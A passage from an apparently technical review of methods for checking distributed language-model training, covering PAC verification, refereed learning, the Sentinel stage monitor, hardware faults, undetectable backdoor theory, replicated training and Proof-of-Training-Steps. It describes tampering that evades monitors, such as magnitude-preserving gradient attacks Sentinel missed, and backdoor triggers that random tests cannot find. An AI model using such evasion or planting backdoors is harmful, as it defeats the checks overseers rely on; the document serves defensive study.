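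The loss may also barely change because the training step is small. Developers of large language models usually make the steps very small towards the end, and one more step of that size would hardly change the loss of any model, finished or not. VeriDL is useful against a server that stops too early, but it compares errors on the training data, so the parties would still need a held-out test to judge the model's quality.

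### Comparing a model with the best possible one

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification to study how much data someone needs to check a model that another party has trained. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard mathematical description of learning from examples. In PAC verification, a powerful but untrusted prover proposes a model, and a verifier with less data decides whether to accept it.

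The definition concerns models that answer yes or no. Let L(h) be the probability that model h gives the wrong answer on a random example, and let L(H) be the lowest such probability for any model in a class H, such as all networks of a certain shape. The model is ε-good if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

A verification procedure must be complete and sound. Completeness means that with an honest prover, the verifier ends up with an ε-good model with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that with a dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, the verifier either rejects or ends up with an ε-good model, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

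Verification is easy if some model in the class makes no mistakes (L(H) = 0). The verifier tests the proposed model on random examples and accepts it if its error rate on them is at most 0.9ε. The number of examples needed is proportional to 1/ε². If ε is 10%, about 15,000 examples are enough for 90% confidence, however large the model is. Learning a model from scratch takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can take arbitrarily many more examples than verification. The result also holds if the best model has a loss of up to ε/2.

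When nobody knows L(H), the lowest possible loss for the model class H, the verifier has no baseline for judging a model's loss. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a model with a loss of 15% could be excellent or very poor compared with others in its class. The verifier can measure the 15% with a small sample, but has no direct way to measure L(H) without searching the whole class.

The prover can help by showing that no model in the class could do much better. Suppose each model predicts that students who studied for at least t hours will pass an exam and everyone else will fail, and the models differ only in t. The prover tells the verifier that 15% of students studied for less than 10 hours and passed, and another 15% studied for more than 20 hours and failed. A model with a cut-off of 10 hours or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a model with a lower cut-off is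 wrong about everyone in the second, so every model is wrong about at least 15% of students. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models made of d such rules, each covering its own range of inputs. The prover describes d pairs of groups, and the verifier tests all the claimed sizes together instead of one by one. This takes about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning takes on the order of d. For d = 1,000,000, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million, before constant factors. The guarantee is looser, however, because the accepted model's loss may be as high as 2L(H) + ε. If the best rule is wrong 15% of the time, the accepted one might be wrong slightly more than 30% of the time.

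Shafer later removed the factor of two, using on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. For every class, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. As a rough illustration, if d were the 8.6 billion parameters of the *Agora* model, √d would be about 93,000, and for ε = 5% this lower bound would be about 37 million labelled examples, before constant factors. That is many more than a typical benchmark contains. The bound does not apply to a test against a fixed threshold, which does not require estimating the best possible loss.

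For some classes, checking a model takes about as many examples as learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class, with about d² possible inputs, where every model answers "no" to exactly half of them. In the hard case, the correct answer is always "yes", so the best model is the one whose "no" answers fall on the inputs that come up least often. The verifier has to find out which inputs those are, and this takes on the order of d examples even with a prover's help.

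The prover can also let the verifier work without a kind of data that is harder to get. For a broad class of functions that includes decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues let the prover look up the correct answer for any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier asks the prover for answers and mixes in questions whose answers it already knows, so it will catch a prover who lies often enough. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends PAC verification to further classes of yes-or-no functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to identity testing, the problem of deciding from samples whether data follow a claimed distribution. The functions in all these classes are much simpler than the large neural networks that parties would train together.

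PAC verification concerns only the model's loss. The definition includes the finished model, the examples it will face and the class of alternatives, but not the training data, the starting parameters or the steps in between. Goldwasser and colleagues left these out deliberately, noting that a cryptographic proof of the computation would not help a client if the supplier had used skewed data or if correct training had still produced a poor model. They want the verifier to reject such a model. By the same reasoning, the verifier should accept an ε-good model even if Bob cheated throughout training. A backdoor of Bob's that affects only one input in a million adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the loss, far less than any realistic ε.

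### Choosing between two models

A verifier with two candidate models can ask which is better without estimating the best possible loss. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies this problem with two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest, though the verifier does not know which. The paper is motivated by tasks where correct answers are expensive to find. In predicting how proteins interact, for example, each answer may take a laboratory experiment.

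Call the models h_0 and h_1. A procedure succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − β, the chosen model h satisfies

L(h) ≤ α × min(L(h_0), L(h_1)) + η.

The verifier will tolerate a loss of up to α times the better model's loss, plus a fixed allowance η. With α = 1 and η = 1%, for example, the chosen model's loss may be at most one percentage point higher than the other model's.

Without a prover, the verifier would need the correct answers for about 1/η² random inputs, or 10,000 for η = 1%, ignoring constant factors. A single untrusted prover can supply most of these answers. Canetti and colleagues adapt a method from Goldwasser and colleagues in which the verifier hides about 1/η examples with known answers among the questions it sends to the prover. If the prover answers 1% of the questions falsely, the probability that none of 300 hidden examples gets a false answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about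 5%.

With two provers, the verifier needs to find at most one correct answer itself. It sends the same 10,000 inputs to both. Any answer they agree on must be right, because one of them is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the verifier picks one disputed input and finds its correct answer, perhaps by running the experiment. This identifies the liar, and the verifier uses the other prover's answers for everything else. The provers still have to find all 10,000 answers, so the method moves most of the work to them.

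The provers can do less work if the verifier also tolerates a relative error, with α = 1 + ε. Inputs on which the two models agree do not help to choose between them, so the provers need correct answers only for inputs on which the models differ. About 1 + 1/ε² of these differing inputs are enough. For ε = 0.5 this is five, before constant factors, although the verifier may have to draw hundreds of inputs to find them.

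The problem is much harder when η = 0, because the models may differ on so few inputs that random sampling would almost never find one. Canetti and colleagues solve this by having the provers check each other's counts. Suppose the models differ on four inputs, two in each half of the set of all possible inputs, but a dishonest prover claims that they differ on five, with three in the first half. The other prover identifies the first half as miscounted. The dishonest prover must then divide its three claimed differences between the two quarters of that half, and at least one of those counts will be false. They continue until a single input is left, which the verifier can check directly. For 30-bit inputs, this takes only 30 rounds, even though there are about a billion possible inputs.

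Once the verifier knows how many differences there are, it picks a random position in the list and asks for the input at that position. It uses the same counting method to confirm that the right number of differences come before that input. This lets the verifier draw random differences, however rare they are. The final procedure still needs only one independently found answer, and the chosen model's loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. If some mistakes count as worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

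To achieve this precision, the provers generally have to examine twice as many inputs for each additional input bit. Canetti and colleagues show that any general method with η = 0 has this problem, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. The provers can work efficiently in special cases, such as when each model's answer depends on only a few known bits of the input.

The verifier also needs to look up the correct answer for any input it chooses and to know how often each input occurs. Without both, it needs at least on the order of 1/η examples. Suppose the two models, h_0 and h_1, differ on only one input, which occurs with probability η. One prover behaves as if h_0 were always right, and the other as if h_1 were. A verifier that can only draw random examples cannot tell which prover is lying until that input comes up, which takes about 1/η draws.

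A group training a language model would gain less from these methods than a laboratory would, because held-out text already contains the correct next word. The group would gain more if it needed expert judgements or experiments to score the model. It would also need two provers who do not cooperate. If Bob and Carol both benefit from the same false answers, they can agree on them, and the verifier will have no dispute to settle. Canetti and colleagues suggest that opposing interests may be enough to keep the provers honest, and they point to a commercial system that uses a related method to check computations.

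A verifier also learns no more about training from refereed learning than from PAC verification. The verifier sees the two models only through their answers to inputs. If Bob tampered with one model and it still had the lower loss, the verifier should choose it over an honestly trained one.

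## Tampering and faults that lower overall performance

A final performance check is enough only if every fault that matters changes the score by more than chance would. Sabotage meant only to make the model worse should be the easiest to detect. Ersoy and colleagues consider such an attack easy to notice from the model's performance or its training and validation loss, although this would not necessarily reveal the attacker. They were discussing an attack by Lu and colleagues that raised perplexity from 59 to 818, which is too large a change to overlook. The effects of milder tampering, or of a chip that fails occasionally, could be harder to distinguish from chance variation.

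Testing the final check requires both tampered runs and similar untampered ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues produced dozens of tampered runs to evaluate Sentinel, their system for monitoring the messages between stages. They repeated most of these runs without the monitor and reported the final loss, so their results can also be used to test the final check.

### How Sentinel monitors the stages

Sentinel checks workers without repeating their calculations. Every message between stages passes through a trusted computer, the verifier, which compares it with earlier messages. The comparison uses statistics simple enough for an ordinary processor. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that renting a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker's machine with a graphics card.

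Each stage has several workers, who hold copies of the same layers and process different examples. The verifier keeps a running average of their activations:

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) h_t

Here h_t is the average of the workers' activations at step t, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the running average changes. In the main experiments, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, which have their own running average. If the running average of one activation is 10 and the workers now send 12 on average, the running average becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2.

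The verifier measures how far each worker's message is from the previous running average in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between the two sets of numbers
- the squared difference after rescaling both sets to the same mean and spread
- the share of numbers that have the opposite sign
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto random directions and compares how the results are distributed

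Honest messages also differ from the average, because every worker has different data. The verifier therefore finds the median and interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of the distances from the past 100 steps, and flags a message whose distance is at least k interquartile ranges from the median. For example, if the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the interquartile range is 0.3, and with the conventional k = 1.5 the verifier accepts distances between 0.55 and 1.45. It keeps adjusting k so that only a small share of past honest messages, such as 1%, would be flagged.

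A message that fails on any of the four measures counts as a violation. The verifier bans a worker after five violations but cancels one violation after 100 clean steps, so an honest worker can avoid a ban despite an occasional odd batch. It bans a worker immediately if the distance is about 100 times the threshold. Training continues when the verifier flags a message. In the backward pass, the verifier replaces the affected gradients with the running average of earlier ones.

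If more than half of a stage's workers exceed the limits at once, the verifier treats this as a change in the data or the model and flags nobody. Sentinel therefore needs an honest majority in every stage. It also needs honest messages to calculate its first averages and limits, so only trusted workers take part in the first 1,000 steps. With a shorter warm-up, the verifier still caught most attackers but also flagged many honest workers. Trusted parties also hold the first layer and the last two throughout the run.

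An honest majority across the whole project does not guarantee one in every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a limit on the number of malicious workers that is safe if the organiser assigns workers to stages at random. For their main set-up, 16 stages of eight workers each, the formula gives a negative number at 95% confidence, so it does not guarantee safety for any number of malicious workers. If each worker has a one-in-four chance of being malicious, a stage of eight lacks an honest majority about 11% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 16 stages lacks one is about 86%. With 64 workers per stage, that second chance falls below 1%. In the main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues avoided the problem by placing exactly two malicious workers in each stage under attack.

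### What the monitor caught

In these experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers for 5,000 steps. A quarter of the malicious workers were active at a time. The researchers tried 12 kinds of tampering with activations and the same 12 with gradients, ranging from meaningless numbers to subtle changes that resembled honest variation. The results on C4, a collection of web text, fall into a few groups:

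| Tampering | Malicious workers banned | Final loss with the monitor | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations, 12 kinds | 92–100% | 3.81–3.84 | 3.89–11.76 |
| Gradients, 5 kinds | 100% | 3.82–3.83 | 3.94–10.81 |
| Gradients, 3 kinds | 75–79% | 3.94–3.97 | 4.17–4.22 |
| Gradients, 4 kinds | 0% | 3.89–3.99 | 3.89–3.99 |

The monitor's recall is the share of malicious workers it bans, and its precision is the share of banned workers that were malicious. For most kinds of activation tampering, both were 100%, and the ban came after six or seven steps, about as soon as the five-violation rule allows. In the worst case for activations, recall was 91.7% and precision 84.6%, which corresponds to catching 22 of 24 malicious workers and banning four honest ones. The monitor was much slower with the three kinds of gradient tampering it only partly caught,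 taking between 100 and 230 steps on average.

The check completely missed four kinds of gradient tampering, all of which left the gradients' size unchanged. This is probably because gradients from different examples point in different directions and largely cancel, so their running average is close to zero. A tampered gradient of the same size can then point the wrong way without being any further from the average than an untampered one.

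Other tests showed that the monitor needs both its memory and its several measures. When the verifier compared messages only with the current average across workers, 77% of the workers it banned were honest and the loss ended at 6.25. Against a mixture of attacks, the final loss was 3.83 with all four measures, but between 3.88 and 10.27 with only one. In one test, the monitor caught every attacker even though they knew its method and kept running averages of their own. It did worse on a model with 4 billion parameters, where it caught 69% of the malicious workers and the loss ended at 3.71, compared with 3.67 for an untouched run.

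### What the final loss would have revealed

Dolatabadi and colleagues do not evaluate a final performance check, so this comparison is an inference from their figures. If the parties had trained without the monitor and tested only the finished model, tampered activations would have given a loss between 3.89 and 11.76, compared with 3.82 for an undisturbed run. The highest loss matches pure guessing, because Llama 3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens and giving each the same probability produces a loss of ln(128,000) ≈ 11.76.

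The four kinds of gradient tampering that the monitor missed raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17. When the researchers repeated two of their experiments with five random seeds each, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.004 in one and 0.008 in the other. If the standard deviation across honest runs is 0.008, a test with the error rates used earlier can reliably detect a rise of about 0.02, so it would clearly catch all four kinds of tampering.

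The seed experiments do not quite match this case, because they involved tampered activations and an active monitor. Honest runs may vary more than those experiments suggest. On FineWeb, another collection of web text, the run without tampering had a loss of 3.818 with the monitor and 3.840 without it, a difference of 0.022. But the same four kinds of tampering gave losses between 3.89 and 4.00, well above both figures. The pattern was similar on a third data set, where the monitor caught a few of the attackers.

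An undetected attack that raises the loss by 0.17 increases perplexity by about 18%, from 46 to 54. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected attacks as negligible, which is fair in comparison with a run that collapses. But their untouched model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.72 in the same number of steps, about 0.1 lower than the model half its size. Undetected tampering could therefore outweigh the improvement from doubling the model's size.

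The monitor also catches tampering that the final check misses. With the monitor on, the runs with tampered activations ended close to the normal loss. A final check would have correctly passed these models, but it would not have shown that about two dozen workers had tried to ruin them. In one test on the larger model, neither check would have been reliable, because the monitor caught none of the attackers and the loss ended only 0.015 above that of the untouched run.

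A final check can reveal damage that the monitor doesn't record, even when the monitor seems to be working. In a 30,000-step run with a smaller model, the monitor caught 86% of the malicious workers, but the final loss was 3.75, against 3.65 for an untouched run. The monitor's records would have listed many bans but shown no sign of the remaining damage. The loss alone could not have shown whether the damage came from attackers the monitor missed or from banning honest workers and replacing gradients.

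All of this assumes an accurate baseline. A baseline error of 0.08, like the one in the earlier example of a forecast from small runs, would be enough to hide the mildest tampering in these experiments.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Dolatabadi and colleagues also give a three-step mathematical argument that undetected tampering can do only limited harm. Let τ be the threshold for the distance measure, γ the share of malicious workers in a stage, and ε the largest change that any of them makes to a message.

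1. Suppose that changing a message or the running average by some amount changes the measured distance by at most L times that amount. The tampering then adds at most L(1 + γ)ε to the distance, because it affects both the message and, through the malicious share, the average. If ε ≤ τ / (L(1 + γ)), this stays within the threshold.
2. A change of size ε alters the gradient for the stage's parameters by at most ζ = γGε, where G measures how much the stages can amplify an error.
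3. Over T training steps, the average squared size of the true gradient is at most A/T + Bζ² + N. A and B are constants, and N comes from the random choice of examples.

The first term, A/T, shrinks as training continues, but the tampering term, Bζ², does not. Training therefore approaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, and the size of that region depends on the threshold. The theorem assumes an honest majority in every stage, a fixed threshold, a smooth loss and limits on how much each stage can amplify a change. It covers stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but in their experiments the researchers used AdamW, a more complex method of updating parameters, and a threshold that changed during training.

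The first step has a gap because it shows that small changes escape detection, while the conclusion requires that every undetected change is small. For example, the share of numbers with the opposite sign stays the same under any change that preserves the signs, however large. A weaker form of the conclusion does hold for the average absolute difference. By the triangle inequality, an undetected change can be no larger than the greatest accepted distance plus the honest message's own distance from the average. But honest activations vary a good deal with the data, so this limit may still allow large changes.

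Even without this gap, the theorem would be weak evidence of how good the model is, because a nearly flat region can have a high loss and nobody has measured the constants for a real network. The measured losses are better evidence, and they show that the monitor can miss tampering that does noticeable harm.

### How an error spreads to honest stages

The amplification factor G depends on how many stages an error passes through. If every stage can increase an error by 20%, ten stages can increase it by a factor of 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. Some kinds of tampering did more damage when applied to activations than to gradients, and Dolatabadi and colleagues offer two reasons. False activations eventually affect every stage, whereas a false gradient affects only the stages before the one that sent it. Activations are also much larger numbers than gradients, which gives a saboteur more room to change them.

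Amplification also makes it hard to find the culprit. Suppose Bob's activations are off by 4%, each later stage increases the error by half, and a verifier flags errors above 10%. Bob's message passes, and so do the next two parties' messages, which are off by 6% and 9%. The next message is off by 13.5%, so the verifier flags the party that sent it, even though that party followed the specification.

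Sentinel handles some of these cases. When a verifier flags a message, it signals the verifiers of later stages to treat further anomalies in that batch as consequences of the first and not record them as violations. This protects honest workers as long as the first flagged message is the one that caused the problem. In the example, the first flagged message is the honest worker's, so that worker gets the violation and only the parties after it are protected.

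The problem is worse when coordinating programs send each batch to whichever worker is free. A malicious worker in a fixed arrangement affects one chain of workers, but with random routing its messages reach every coordinating program and distort all their running averages. Honest messages may then look abnormal, and Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the system could flag every honest worker in a stage as malicious.

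Something similar seems to have happened in one of their tests with a fixed arrangement, which used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and made 37.5% of the workers in each attacked stage malicious. The monitor had a recall of 100% and a precision of 37.5% against one kind of activation tampering. These figures imply that it flagged every worker in those stages, honest or not. The final loss was 3.77, compared with 3.72 for an untouched run. That difference would have indicated a problem but not which workers had caused it.

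### When faulty chips show in the loss

Hardware faults provide a test case with no attacker trying to stay hidden. Ma and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on each of 15 faulty machines. The training loss was nearly identical to that on a healthy machine, but the parameters moved steadily away from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. On one faulty machine, the two models stayed identical until the first error, at about step 450, and then began to diverge quickly.

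The parameters diverged at a similar rate on most of the machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the divergence. Once a small error has slightly changed the course of training, ordinary training steps increase the difference between the two models.

The faults were more visible in the fine-tuning runs, where one model got every CosmosQA question wrong. But on OpenbookQA, the loss never jumped. Most models trained on faulty machines answered 14% to 17% of those questions differently from the healthy model, while reshuffling the training data changed about 19% of the answers.

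An exact comparison with a healthy machine would have exposed all these errors, but step-level checks that need less computation might have missed some. Ma and colleagues tried a checksum method for matrix products, related to Freivalds' algorithm, but it did not reliably detect the errors. They suggest repeating some of the work instead.

Real faults occur unpredictably, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, created artificial ones. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a small language model with 60 million parameters. Ten fault-free runs of 1,000 steps had an average loss of 4.30, with a variation of 0.006 between seeds. They then injected one type of fault at different rates:

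| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A final check would easily detect the two highest fault rates. It would probably also detect one fault per 100 steps, if the parties knew the baseline this precisely. The effect of a single fault in the whole run is too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. A fault that lasted one step left the loss at 4.30, while one that lasted nine steps raised it to 4.35. In a wider set of tests, every faulty run ended with different parameters from its fault-free counterpart, even when its loss was normal.

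In a longer experiment, Altenbernd and colleagues trained the same model for 10,000 steps with a fault about once every 100 steps. The loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and they estimate that each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Averaged over roughly 100 faults, the rise is about 0.001 per fault, half the standard deviation of 0.002 between fault-free runs. If the damage is additive, a final check could reliably detect such faults only once there were about five of them. But losing 40 steps out of 10,000 hardly matters to someone who only wants a good model, so missing a single fault is not a flaw in the final check for that purpose.

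The researchers also tested a step-level remedy, a program that checks for sudden changes in the size of the parameter updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This brought the loss back to 3.50 and slowed training by only about 1%. However, they did not inject faults during the repeated steps, and a chip with a persistent defect might produce the same error again.

### Why an early fault can fade

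Training corrects many errors because each step lowers the loss from the parameters' current values. Suppose a model has one parameter, its best value is 3, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. If a fault moves the parameter from 3 to 4, it is 0.59 from its best value after five clean steps and only 0.005 after 50. A fault five steps before the end of training therefore does much more damage to the finished model than the same fault 50 steps before the end. Training steps also get smaller towards the end of a run, which makes recovery from a late fault even slower.

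A real network has many sets of parameters that work about equally well. After a fault, training may lead to a different set, so the loss can return to normal even if the parameters still differ from those of a run without the fault.

Recovery also requires the training procedure to keep working. Developers usually limit the overall size of the gradient at each step, which is called gradient clipping. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient permanently stopped training. Their optimizer, the program that updates the parameters, divides each update by a running measure of past gradient sizes. The fault made that measure infinite, so all later updates to the affected parameters were zero.

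Some faults have longer-lasting effects than others, even when training continues normally. *TrainSDC* attributes the difference to where in a layer the faults occur. In a language model's attention mechanism, numbers called queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and numbers called values carry the information it receives. Errors in the values caused large jumps in the loss, but these faded as later layers rescaled the numbers and clean training steps followed. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, because the softmax function converts queries and keys into weights between 0 and 1, which limits the errors' immediate effect. But they changed which tokens the model learned from, and they left the largest differences in loss at the end of training.

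The lasting effect can still be small. When the researchers corrupted ten numbers at a time in a billion-parameter model, 813 times in about 800 steps, the final loss rose by 0.017. This was far more than the difference between repeated clean runs with the same data, but it is close to the smallest increase a final check could detect if honest runs varied as much as in the Sentinel experiments. When the researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, training broke down completely.

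## Tampering that ordinary performance tests miss

Flipped signs, corrupted gradients and failing chips affect training as a whole, so the average loss rises if they do enough damage. Other tampering causes harm on only a few inputs and leaves almost every answer unchanged. A final performance check can find this tampering only if the test includes some of those inputs and someone notices what is wrong with the answers. The parties must also test the same model they later use, which is hard to guarantee when each party keeps its own layers.

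### How many tests it takes to find a rare fault

If tampering changes the model's answers on a fraction q of inputs, average accuracy falls by at most q, even if every changed answer goes from right to wrong. When q is one in 10,000, the drop is at most 0.01 percentage points, about a hundredth of the smallest drop that a test with 10,000 questions can reliably detect. Validation loss has no such limit, because a model can be confidently wrong, but it would also barely change. If the loss on each affected input rose by 10, the average would rise by 0.001, which is less than the variation between random seeds in the Sentinel experiments.

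The parties therefore have to look at individual answers. If they draw n test inputs at random, the chance that the tampering affects none of them is

(1 − q)^n.

If tampering affects a fraction q = 1/10,000 of inputs, there is about a 37% chance that n = 10,000 randomly chosen test inputs include none of the affected ones. A 95% chance of including at least one requires about 3/q tests, or 30,000.

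| Share of inputs affected | Largest possible fall in accuracy | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 point | practically zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points | 99% | 3,000,000 |

Even if the tests include affected inputs, the bad answers can go unnoticed. A model with 80% accuracy gets about 6,000 of 30,000 questions wrong anyway, so three more mistakes do not stand out. To find them, a reviewer has to judge each answer and recognise what is unusual about it, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the reviewer recognises only half of the bad answers, the parties need about 60,000 tests. If the reviewer also wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000, those tests will produce about 60 false alarms along with about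 three real cases.

This calculation suits accidental faults, which affect test inputs about as often as they affect real ones. A backdoor's trigger almost never comes up by chance, but anyone who knows it can use it whenever they like. If the trigger is a secret sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten million years, so random testing will not find the trigger.

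*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to detect fraudulent returns. The authority might confirm that the model is right 90% of the time on a random sample of returns, and never learn that the supplier has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Ersoy and colleagues showed with their middle-stage backdoor that split training does not prevent this kind of tampering.

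### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

Some backdoors would remain hidden under any practical amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The paper's two main theorems differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

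In the first, the tester can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. The theorem holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also assumes they exist. Without the key, the tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so the two have practically the same accuracy. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help the tester make new ones. Someone who examined the parameters might notice the backdoor but still could not find an input that triggered it.

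In the second theorem, the backdoor remains undetectable even to a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. But the theorem covers a much simpler kind of model, with one hidden layer whose parameters keep their random starting values while training adjusts only the output layer. It also needs a stronger assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Anyone who learns how the trainer altered one input can use the backdoor on other inputs by altering them in the same way. The researchers call this result a proof of concept, since developers normally train all the layers.

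Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a related result for a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The tester again has all the parameters, but this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

The theorems in both papers rule out a general-purpose test that could take any finished model and certify that it has no backdoor. They don't show that Bob could plant an undetectable one, because the saboteur in these papers trains the whole model and Bob holds only one stage.

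In the second theorem, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that every training calculation was correct would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers, that the trainer could prove they were properly random, or that several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

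### Repeating part of the training on other servers

Someone who checks the training process looks for any departure from the agreed training, so they don't need to find the backdoor's trigger. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) develops such a check for a client who pays cloud companies to train a model.

1. The client divides the training into sub-runs of k steps. A primary server carries out all of them and returns the model after each one.
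2. For m of the sub-runs, the client sends the same starting model and instructions to n − 1 other servers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
4. Honest servers' models should differ from one another by similar, small amounts. The client finds the most tightly clustered set of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the primary server's distances belong with them.

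For example, 16 servers form 120 pairs. If eight servers are honest, 28 of the pairs consist of two honest servers, so the client looks for the 28 distances that vary least.

A saboteur can change how a model behaves while keeping its parameters close to honest ones, so the client can miss tampering if it compares only parameters. Jia and colleagues therefore mostly use Zest, which measures the distance between models by hiding parts of some reference inputs and comparing how each model's answers change. They also tested saboteurs who knew about Zest and trained their models to imitate an honest one on such inputs. This reduced the distances, but not enough for the models to pass.

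Most of the experiments used image classifiers, with eight honest servers and eight that each tried to plant a different backdoor. In 15 such tests, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one honest server. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

These figures apply only to the sub-runs that the client repeats. If a saboteur can plant the backdoor in a single step, the chance that the client repeats that step is mk/T, the share of the run's T steps that the client repeats. Suppose a run has 50 sub-runs of 2,000 steps each, and the client repeats five of them on two other servers. This adds 20% to the work and has a 10% chance of covering the tampered step. Models tend to forget a backdoor unless the saboteur keeps reinforcing it, which improves the client's odds. If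 the saboteur has to tamper with ten of the 50 sub-runs, the client has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of them. To repeat every step on two other servers, the client would have to pay for the whole run three times.

Repeating a sub-run also gives no information about earlier sub-runs. When Jia and colleagues started honest servers from a model that already had a backdoor, the servers correctly passed, but the backdoor remained.

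The method needs at least three servers, two of them honest. With only three, there is just one distance between honest servers, too few to form a cluster, so the researchers had each server do the same job five times. The method then identified the malicious server, but only because most of the servers were honest. With one job per server, the usual statistical test needed about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy. The method also assumes that malicious servers do not cooperate. When the researchers made the training steps ten times as large, the method failed because even honest results varied widely. Zest works only for models that sort inputs into categories, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text.

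In split training, the other servers would need Bob's layers and the messages he received, which weakens shared governance just as duplicating every stage does.

### Repeating only the last layers

An auditor can save work by repeating only part of each training step. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Proof-of-Training-Steps. After each step, the trainer sends the auditor the new parameters and declares the data, settings and random seed that produced them. The auditor starts from the previous parameters and runs the same data through the whole model, but calculates new parameters only for the last layer or the last few. The backward pass starts at the output, so the auditor can stop it after those layers. The auditor rejects the step if the distance between these parameters and the trainer's exceeds a threshold based on repeated honest runs. The check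 was up to three times as fast as the training step.

Seddik and colleagues tested whether the check would reveal a trainer who secretly replaced some of the declared examples with poisoned ones. They fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, the distance rose clearly above its level in honest training when the trainer poisoned 10% of a batch. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the last layer showed a clear change only at 50%, and the auditor had to include more layers to improve detection. This weakness is serious because poisoning 10% of the examples harmed that model most. It refused an average of 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, compared with 16% to 43% for the others, although the results varied widely between runs.

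The researchers report how much the distances grew, but not how often an auditor would catch a saboteur or accuse an honest trainer. Their results therefore cannot be compared directly with the 99.6% for replicated training. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer and has to check every step separately. Checking several steps at once made the comparison less reliable, because the auditor's early layers stayed frozen while the trainer's had changed. The method is poorly suited to low-rank adaptation, which leaves the last layer's parameters unchanged.

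Split training creates a further problem because the auditor accepts the early layers without checking their updates. The auditor can still catch poisoned data, which affects the last layer too, but would probably miss a change that Bob made only to his own middle stage. Checking his stage as well would use up much of the time saved by skipping the early layers.

Replicated training and Proof-of-Training-Steps also cannot reveal poisoned examples in the data that everyone agreed to use, because an honest server would train on those examples too and reproduce the backdoor.

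### Could targeted safety tests replace these checks?

The parties could instead test the finished model for the particular behaviour they fear, using inputs chosen to elicit it. They can ask the model directly for dangerous instructions. If they have the parameters, they can also use trigger inversion, which searches for text that makes the model give a suspicious response.

Such tools have a mixed record. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector for image classifiers, looks for an unusually small change that pushes images into one category. Jia and colleagues found that half of their backdoored models passed its check after the saboteur adjusted a single training setting.

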